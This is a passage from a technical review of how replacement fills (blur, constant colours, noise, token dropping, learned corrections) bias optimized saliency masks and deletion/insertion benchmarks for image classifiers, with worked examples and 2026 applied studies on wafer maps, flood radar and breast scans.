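If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, a pool mask should cover the dog too, because another classifier could use the dog. This would lower the localization error but hide the classifier's reliance on snow, which is the mistake a user most needs to see. In a ROAR test, the pool masks also removed more information than the fixed-classifier masks. This is expected, because ROAR trains new classifiers, which can use any evidence left in the image.

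Phang and colleagues checked that the masks depend on the classifier by randomizing the weights in more and more of its layers, and the masks changed increasingly. But the generator takes the classifier's internal signals as input, so scrambling those signals would change the masks in any case.

### Layer masking in convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, regard a retrained model as only a surrogate for the original and leave the weights alone. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the image. At each convolutional or pooling layer, it does the following:

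1. Set everything inside the hole to zero.
2. Extend the visible values into the hole by giving each cell along its rim the average of its visible neighbours, and repeat until the border is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Mark an output as visible if the filter touched at least one visible input.

Step 2 prevents the filters from reacting to a sharp edge between the image and the zeros. Near the end of the network, the method averages each signal over only the visible part of the image instead of the whole image. If nothing is missing, these steps leave the original classifier's output unchanged.

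The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over all shares of missing 16-by-16 patches from none to all:

| Order of removal | Black patches | Grey patches | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Most salient first | 34% | 37% | 48% |
| Least salient first | 58% | 62% | 70% |

When the removed parts of an image are filled with black or grey patches, removing parts at random does more damage than removing the most important parts first. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest this is because scattered squares resemble a maze or crossword, whereas the most salient patches usually form one connected area. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first does more damage, as one would expect. This is better evidence than higher accuracy alone that the network is responding to the missing content.

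They also tested whether a classifier could identify a masked object from the outline of the mask. They covered each object with a mask of its exact shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This scrambling removes the outline that could let a classifier recognize, for example, a pair of sunglasses. Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so it seems to leak the least information through the mask's shape.

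This test also revealed a limit of retraining. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches handled large grey areas well, but still seemed to use the outline of the grey area to recognize some classes, including sunglasses. Training with randomly placed patches can teach a network to ignore grey, but not to ignore the outline of a grey area shaped like the object it covers.

Layer masking still uses some fill. The padding in step 2 is a local-average fill, though it is only a few cells wide and is redone at every layer. Step 4 also shrinks holes, since a 3-by-3 filter turns a hole 16 cells wide into one 14 cells wide. The method keeps all the original weights, but the rule for treating the edge of a hole is a choice, and a different rule could give a different mask.

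Balasubramanian and Feizi tested explanations only with LIME, on 512 images. They greyed out the 20 16-by-16 patches that LIME ranked most important. Accuracy fell to 33% when LIME had used layer masking to produce the ranking, compared with 61% when it had used grey patches and 70% when it had used black ones. The layer-masking explanations also matched the object's outline better, although that would not be an advantage for a classifier that relies on the background.

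An optimized mask would need a further step, because the method is defined for masks of zeros and ones. Putting an intermediate value $m$ into the padding formula gives a pixel surrounded by visible ones the value

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a weighted average of its immediate surroundings. That is the familiar blend again, with its half-transparent images. Drawing binary masks from adjustable probabilities, as FIDO does, would avoid most of them.

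### Dropping tokens, and what a gradient needs instead

A vision transformer can leave out patches without special training or modification, and in the experiments of Jain and colleagues this greatly reduced missingness bias. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this ability to look for unintended cues such as watermarks. They remove one of an image's 196 tokens at a time, record how far confidence in the correct class falls, and compare the results for tokens inside and outside the object's bounding box. Among models with the same architecture, reliance on the surroundings varied substantially with how the model was trained.

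Token removal has been described as true absence because no replacement value enters the model. This is reasonable when one token is removed, since 195 of the 196 remain. But a preservation mask might keep only 20, and a transformer trained on full sets has not been trained on such inputs, just as a convolutional network has not been trained on grey patches. Some transformers are pretrained on images with most patches hidden, which should help, although later training on complete images could weaken the effect.

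Removing one token at a time also misses evidence that appears twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the classifier, removing one doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of zero. A deletion mask can find such a pair because it removes several patches together.

But a token is either in the list or not, so gradient descent can't remove it in small steps. The smallest region the mask can remove is a patch of 256 pixels, even if half of it shows an ear and the other half sky. The mask has 14 by 14 values, a quarter as many as the 28-by-28 grid of Fong and Vedaldi.

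A graded attention weight would solve the problem of the missing gradient. In each attention layer, a token $i$ collects information from every token $j$ as a weighted average of their values $v_j$, with weights that depend on scores $s_{ij}$. A mask value $m_j$ for each patch can enter this average directly:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}$$

When every $m_j$ is 1, this is the original transformer. Setting $m_j = 0$ stops the other tokens from receiving anything from patch $j$, which has the same effect as dropping the patch, as long as the final layer ignores it too. For example, suppose three patches have attention weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 1, 0 and 0. The output is 0.5 without masking, 0.33 when the first patch's mask value is 0.5, and 0 when that mask value is 0.

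At the intact image, the gradient within one layer is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial m_j} = a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the original attention weight. It has the same form as the blend gradient, but the average of all the patches takes the place of the fill. A patch gets no gradient here if its value equals that average, and in that case leaving it out would not change the layer's output either. The blind spot of a black fill has no such justification.

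Transformers still aren't trained on half-weighted patches, so the values in a finished mask would need to be rounded to 0 or 1 and the result checked with the tokens actually dropped. The text experiment of Hase and colleagues comes closest to this design, since it randomly switches attention on or off for whole words and passes gradients through that random choice. Kang and colleagues did not optimize a mask.

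### Correcting the output without retraining

The method that Sridhar and colleagues proposed in 2026, MCal, leaves the classifier and the fill as they are and adjusts only the raw class scores $z$ of a masked image:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ on pairs of intact and randomly masked inputs, so that the corrected scores for the masked version predict the class the classifier gave the intact one. This fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. The amount of bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the correction works better with a separate $W$ and $b$ for each level of masking.

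On medical images, texts and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or built-in support for missing values did. Accuracy stayed at least comparable at every level of masking. On two of the tables, built-in support increased the bias of XGBoost, a decision-tree method, so missing values can still bias the predictions of a model that accepts them. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial enough for a linear correction to remove.

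That conclusion is about predictions and may not extend to masks. If the correction only adds a constant to each score, it cannot change a mask optimized on the raw score, because the gradient of a constant is zero. It could change a mask optimized on the softmax probability by moving the optimization to a steeper or flatter part of the softmax curve. If $W$ also mixes the classes, the mask explains a combination of the original scores, such as "tumor" minus a fraction of "healthy".

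MCal also uses only the classifier's scores, so it applies the same correction whenever the scores are the same, even if one mask hides the tumor and another covers the brain scan with distracting black squares. The purpose of a correction is to distinguish these two cases.

Sridhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans (SHAP is based on Shapley values). Both improved, but neither method optimizes a mask. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a full $W$ and $b$ would have 1,001,000 parameters, so the researchers warn of overfitting and suggest a diagonal $W$ instead.

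A further difficulty is that an optimizer would search for masks with the lowest or highest corrected score, and these can differ greatly from the random masks used to fit the correction. Refitting the correction on the optimized masks and repeating the search would show whether the marked region stays the same.

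## Testing a mask with the same replacement and with others

The obvious test of a finished mask is to replace the region it marks and see whether the class score falls. Most papers turn this into two numbers:

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\bigl(e^{\text{del}}_k\bigr), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\bigl(e^{\text{ins}}_k\bigr)$$

Here $e^{\text{del}}_k$ is the photograph with its $k$ most important pixels replaced, and $e^{\text{ins}}_k$ is an image of pure fill with only those $k$ pixels restored. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both tests need a fill, so the person running them has to choose one, as the person who made the mask did.

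### Fitting and testing on the same effect

Testing a mask with the same fill used to optimize it is circular. A search that uses blur looks for a region whose blurring lowers the score. Blurring that region again and finding a low score confirms that the search worked. It cannot show whether the score fell because content was lost or because the model reacted to the blur, since the search rewarded both equally.

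In the earlier example of a mask with 28 by 28 cells, the optimizer selected the 392 cells where small reactions to the fill, unrelated to content, lowered the score. Together, these reactions lowered it by 0.39. A second test with the same fill gives 0.39 again, because the cells were selected for their reactions to that fill. With another fill whose small reactions are unrelated to those of the first, the same 392 cells change the score by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

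Testing a mask with the same fill used to optimize it can still show that the search failed, or that the mask loses its effect when its values are rounded to 0 and 1. This test is much less useful for comparing methods, because it favours whichever method used that fill during optimization.

Some methods now optimize the deletion and insertion scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce maps this way. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so the method uses a soft ranking in which each pixel can partly belong to several ranks. During training it ranks regions on a grid of varying size, partly to suppress pixel-level shortcuts, the same concern that led Fong and Vedaldi to smooth their masks. For such a network, a good deletion score with the training fill mainly shows that training succeeded.

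### The two tests from 2017

Fong and Vedaldi ran one test that reuses blur and another that changes the fill. The first compares how small a region each saliency method needs to suppress the score:

1. Scale the map to values from 0 to 1 and cut it off at a threshold.
2. Draw the tightest box around what remains.
3. Blur the image inside the box and run GoogLeNet on the result.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and record the smallest box that suppresses the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%.

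The optimized masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. A box discards the mask's outline and any fine pattern inside it, so a faint pattern in the mask cannot explain this result. A reaction to blur still could, because the optimizer had chosen its region by blurring it, while the competing methods had not chosen theirs that way.

The percentages are again relative to the fully blurred photograph, so if the classifier still gives the class a high probability on that photograph, it may give the same label even at 90% suppression.

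In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a competing method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, and blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. They count this against the competing map. But the probability could have risen either because the sharp bumper was evidence against "truck" or because the blurred one was evidence for it.

Their transfer test avoids the circularity. They blurred the finished masks further, converted them to binary masks at thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and used these to edit 5,000 ImageNet images with blur, noise and a constant colour. As the threshold rose, GoogLeNet's score fell quickly under all three fills.

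This result is the 2017 paper's best evidence that the masks mark regions that matter to the classifier. The search had used only blur, so it could not have fitted the masks to noise or a constant colour, and simplifying the masks had removed most of their fine structure.

Fong and Vedaldi do not report a control for this test, such as replacing a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. A control matters because a higher threshold also replaces a larger area, and replacing more of an image usually lowers the score wherever the region lies. Jain and colleagues later showed how quickly a ResNet-50 changes its predictions when randomly chosen patches turn black. If a mask suppresses the score by 90% with a grey fill and the control region suppresses it by 60%, only the 30-point difference depends on where the mask lies.

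All three fills also remove fine detail and leave a visible border around the region. If the classifier reacts to either, its score would drop under every fill, so agreement between the three is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests. Because the curves are averages, they can also hide individual photographs where the mask works only with blur.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. For the three-pixel classifier in the section on constant fills, a black fill gave a mask over the two brighter pixels. Replacing those pixels with white raises the score from 1.5 to 2.1, so the mask fails the transfer test badly. But the classifier uses both pixels, and the failure comes from the white fill.

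### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of fill affects comparisons between explanation methods. They computed deletion scores for over 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet validation images. Across all their experiments, they generated more than 20,000 explanations and used 11 fills:

- Single colours: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the image.
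- Noise drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- Shuffled pixels, taken either from the whole image or from the surrounding area.
- Images with scrambled frequencies, where either the strengths or the positions of the underlying striped patterns are mixed up.

Blur is not among them, so the results do not show directly how a blur test ranks methods.

The methods' ranking under the deletion score depended strongly on the fill. A method could rank among the best with one fill and be mediocre with another, even though its maps and the classifier stayed the same. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a fill that favors it. The ranking was also unstable for a vision transformer.

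Picard and colleagues show that the problem arises even with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. They ask which order of deleting pixels gives the lowest score. With a zero fill, deleting pixel $i$ lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best order starts with the pixel that has the largest $w_i x_i$. Four methods give exactly this order for a linear classifier: gradient times input, integrated gradients, the sliding-square method, and RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the score they produce.

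They then consider adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. In this case, they name two other methods as optimal: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Both put the largest weight first.

The order in this second result appears to be reversed. Noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 to a pixel on average, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive. To keep the deletion score low, the order should therefore start with the smallest weight. The main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights under added noise but also on the image under a zero fill.

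In their experiments, noise replaces the pixels instead of being added to them, which leads to yet another order. The table gives average deletion scores for a classifier with weights (3, 2, 1) and the image (0.3, 0.8, 0.6):

| Order of deletion | Zero fill | Noise added | Noise as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 (largest weight times pixel first) | **0.70** | 5.27 | 2.87 |
| 1, 2, 3 (largest weight first) | 0.93 | 5.43 | 3.27 |
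| 3, 2, 1 (smallest weight first) | 1.13 | **4.77** | 2.80 |
| 2, 3, 1 (largest weight times pixel minus 0.5 first) | 0.80 | 4.93 | **2.63** |

Lower is better, and a different mask does best under each fill. Off-distribution inputs cause no trouble in this example, because a linear classifier follows the same rule everywhere. The rankings would therefore depend on the fill even with a perfectly behaved classifier.

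### Why insertion looks more stable

The insertion score should depend on the fill just as much, and Picard and colleagues extend their linear result to it. But on the ResNet-50, the insertion rankings barely changed across the 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, which Picard and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the test.

To measure how unfamiliar an image is to a classifier, they use the distance to its nearest neighbour among the training images:

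$$D(e) = \min_i \lVert h(e) - h(x_i)\rVert$$

Here $h$ stands for the network's internal features and $x_i$ runs over the training images. A large $D$ means that the edited image's features are unlike those of any training image. They computed $D$ at every step of both tests and found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score comes from images close to it.

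The 80% figure is partly a choice of presentation, because the plots mark the steps that supply the first 80% of the area under each curve and show the distance at those steps. It is safer to conclude that most of the insertion score comes from strange images than to treat 80% as a measured boundary.

The shapes of the two curves explain much of the contrast. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9, and deletion lowers this steadily to 0 over the first 20% of pixels. Then 80% of the area under the curve comes from images with at most 11% of their pixels replaced. Now suppose insertion raises the probability from 0 to 0.9 over the first 20% of pixels, after which it stays level. The first 80% of the area then comes from images that are still at least 18% fill, and many of these are almost entirely fill.

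Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion rewards methods for making an unfamiliar input familiar to the model as quickly as possible. If the same methods do this well under every fill, their ranking is stable but gives little information about the original photograph. This also matters for preservation masks, which usually leave most of the image replaced, as in the early steps of insertion. The insertion rankings were somewhat less stable on the vision transformer.

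A large distance $D$ is a good warning sign of missingness bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out, because $D$ is computed from the features of the classifier under test. A classifier that mistakes black squares for a crossword puzzle may represent the masked image much like a real crossword, and this error would make $D$ small.

### A fill made for one classifier

A good fill should remove information without producing unnatural images. Picard and colleagues measured removal by averaging the raw class scores as the fill spread over the image, with a lower average meaning better removal. None of the existing fills did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data.

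They also ran a ResNet-50 on images that contained only fill. The classifier should give every class about the same score on an empty image, but it confidently predicted particular classes for most of the eight fills tested.

Their alternative is to construct a fill that is blank to one specific network. They search for an image whose features in the last layer before the class scores are all zero:

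$$\min_{\varphi}\; \bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $r$ and $\varphi$ are the strengths and positions of the striped patterns that make up an image, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns these numbers back into the image. The search fixes the strengths at their dataset averages and adjusts only the positions, which gives the fill some of the texture of photographs. If the features reach zero, the class scores are only the constants the final layer adds for each class.

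In their comparison, this fill offered a better compromise than the existing ones. It also cannot restore the snow behind a husky, because it does not depend on the photograph. But the comparison is partly circular, because a fully replaced image scores well on both measures as a result of what the search optimized. When all features are zero, the class scores give as little evidence for any class as the network allows, and the nearest-neighbour distance is the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. Partly replaced images are a fairer test. Their features may be far from zero, since a patch cut from a blank image can still form an edge with the photograph around it.

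The search for a fill may stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. The fills they made for nine networks look very different, so two classifiers tested this way do not receive the same edited images. They suggest that the fill could also help methods that replace pixels to make an explanation. This needs caution with optimized masks, because if a textured fill differs from the sky almost everywhere, the optimizer can use the contrast to create shapes there.

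### Scores designed to depend less on the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, also found that the ranking of methods changed with the fill. They proposed combining the two tests into one number, the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{Ins} - \text{Del}$$

Subtracting one score from the other can cancel part of the fill's effect. Suppose method A marks scattered pixels, and the fill's artifacts lower both its scores by 0.20. Method B marks a compact area, and the artifacts lower both its scores by only 0.05. The artifacts then give A an advantage of 0.15 in the deletion test and B the same advantage in the insertion test, but they don't affect the difference between each method's two scores. This works only if the artifacts have the same effect when the marked pixels are replaced as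 when all the others are, which is unlikely when one area is much larger than the other.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 10 fills and 12 explanation methods, and its rankings still changed with the fill. They describe it as just as unstable as the separate scores. They attribute the disagreement to Blücher and colleagues using only fills that remove relatively little information. If that is right, the combined score ranks methods consistently across similar, mild fills but not across the full range.

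*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) describes R-OMS, another measure by Blücher and colleagues, which rates a fill by how confident the classifier remains in the original class after the edit. The reasoning is that implausible fills suppress this confidence and plausible ones preserve it. But a fill that removes almost nothing also preserves it, so a high value needs a separate check that the evidence is gone.

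*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROAD, which changes the fill instead of the score and, unlike ROAR, needs no retraining. Its fill, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some of those neighbours are also missing, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, which makes the filled pixels harder to distinguish from real ones.

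In a single row of pixels, for example, suppose two are missing between values of 0.2 and 0.8. The equations are

$$p_1 = \frac{0.2 + p_2}{2}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{p_1 + 0.8}{2}$$

and the solution is 0.4 and 0.6, an even ramp across the gap. This repairs scattered holes very well, and it turns a large hole into a smooth surface stretched between its edges.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that researchers developed methods such as ROAD because of evidence that fixed replacement values can distort test results. But ROAD is only a partly independent test of a mask optimized with blur. ROAD and blur both rebuild a region from its surroundings, so both preserve a clear sky and erase fur. A constant colour or noise differs more from blur, so it is more likely to expose a mask that depends on blur.

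### Wafer maps, flood images and breast scans

Applied studies from 2026 show how much the choice of replacement matters outside ImageNet. They evaluate other kinds of saliency map, but with the same test used for optimized masks.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied classifiers that detect defects on semiconductor wafers. Their dataset has 172,950 labelled wafer maps in nine classes, resized to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained four networks and paired each with an explanation method suited to its design. They used Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's signals with their gradients, for three of the networks. For the fourth, ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which tracks how a transformer passes information between patches.

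Their main test uses a zero fill, because zero is the value of the background around the wafer. They then repeated it with a blur of σ = 3 on 198 maps, with one trained copy of each network:

| Network and explanation | Deletion score, zero fill | Deletion score, blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
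| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny ranks first by a wide margin with a zero fill but second to last with blur. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the classifier to recognize. The arithmetic supports this, since a pattern with a period of 16 pixels, a quarter of the image's width, keeps half its contrast at σ = 3. If the classifier still assigns a high probability to a fully blurred wafer, even a perfect ranking would be unlikely to get a low deletion score. The reversal may therefore be due more to this blur than to the explanations.

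Jia and colleagues also compare the zero-fill results with a random pixel order, a control that the 2017 transfer test lacked. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 for the ResNet and 0.544 for DenseNet121, while random orders scored 0.498 and 0.508, so the Grad-CAM maps were no better than chance in this test. Attention rollout scored 0.221, against 0.480 for a random order.

With the zero fill, RISE scored best of all the methods, at 0.091 to 0.130 across the four networks. But RISE builds its maps by multiplying the image by random masks, which is also a zero fill, so the test measures the same effect that RISE used to build its maps. The comparison with blur leaves out RISE, so it cannot show how much of this advantage would remain.

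The same pairing did poorly on photographs of industrial products, which the networks had to classify as defective or good. For the ResNet, RISE had a deletion score of 0.886 and Grad-CAM 0.413. For DenseNet121, RISE scored 0.938, so the network's confidence stayed high through almost all of the deletion. One possible reason is that a blanked-out patch itself looks like a defect. Using the same fill in both places therefore helps a method but does not guarantee a good score.

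Schlegel and Hänsch examined a network that marks water in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from eleven floods. They replaced one 32-by-32 patch at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. Five fills gave strikingly different explanations:

- The lowest value in the image mostly marked dry land as important. Calm water is dark in radar images, so this fill turns land into something that looks like water.
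- The average value of the background gave results that changed from scene to scene. In some images, water supported the prediction and land disturbed it, and in others the pattern was reversed.
- A colour sampled from nearby pixels and a patch from another image gave maps similar to those from the background average, probably because most of the dataset is background.
- Shuffling the pixels within a patch mainly marked the shoreline, where shuffling mixes land and water.

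A user who saw only one of these maps could conclude that the network relies on land, on water or on the shoreline. Each map may correctly describe how the network responds to one kind of edit, but no single map shows what the network uses to find water.

Their deletion test had the same problem. They first replaced regions with Gaussian noise, but the network labelled the noisy areas as water whatever had been there, and it no longer detected real water reliably. They switched to replacing water with the average background value and background with the average water value, and tested 44 images that were not too cloudy. No fill was best in every kind of scene. Maps that ranked water first caused the sharpest drops, which in one group of images came within the first 10% of the deletion.

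The new test removes one class by inserting the other, so it measures the effect of adding evidence for the second class as well as losing evidence for the first. It also replaces water with the same background average that one of the five fills uses, which gives maps made with that fill a partly circular advantage. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that the good scores for pixel shuffling may be coincidental, because shuffling breaks up small patches of water and marks them as important for the wrong reason.

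A fill can also make a test unable to distinguish good maps from bad ones. Poolpol and colleagues tested explanations for a transformer that sorts breast scans into three classes, using 116 test samples. The table shows three of their seven rankings, with lower scores being better:

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
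| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The lead changes between the two real methods, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking changed. The random order shows a clearer difference. With black patches, it scores almost as well as the best methods, and every score is close to one third, about what guessing among three classes would give. The replacement value was far outside the normal range of the scans and seems to have disrupted the network's predictions no matter which patches it covered. With attention masking, which blocks the patches inside the transformer, the gap between the random order and the best methods is 0.176.

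### What to report with a mask

Anyone who publishes an optimized mask should describe the fill precisely enough for others to reproduce it. For a constant fill, this means giving the colour and saying whether zero is measured before or after subtracting the training average. For noise, it means giving the distribution and saying whether the search drew new samples at every step. For blur, it means giving σ, the kernel size, the image resolution and the operator (blend, variable-width kernel or pyramid). For a generated fill, it means giving the generator's name and version.

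The report should also give the classifier's raw scores for the original image, the masked image and an image that consists entirely of fill. This last score shows how much evidence the fill leaves behind or adds. Percentages relative to the fully filled image are useful only alongside these raw scores.

Finally, the same region needs a test under at least one other fill, preferably one that fails in a different way. Blur and a constant colour are a better pair than blur and ROAD's imputation. A control region of the same size and shape, placed elsewhere in the photograph, shows how much of each drop depends on location. For a mask over a dog's head that covers 6% of the image, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

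| Edited image | Blur, σ = 10 | Dataset average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Head replaced | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Same shape over the background | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Whole image replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The head matters under both fills. Blurring the background barely changes the probability, but placing the grey shape there lowers it by 0.29, so part of the grey fill's effect when it covers the head may come from the shape itself.

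If the score had stayed at 0.85 with the grey head, the next step would be to check whether the head was already close to that grey. If it wasn't, the original drop could be a reaction to blur, or the grey shape could be adding evidence for "dog". A third fill would help separate these explanations. Rerunning the whole search with the second fill is a stricter check, because it shows whether the optimizer finds the head without blur.
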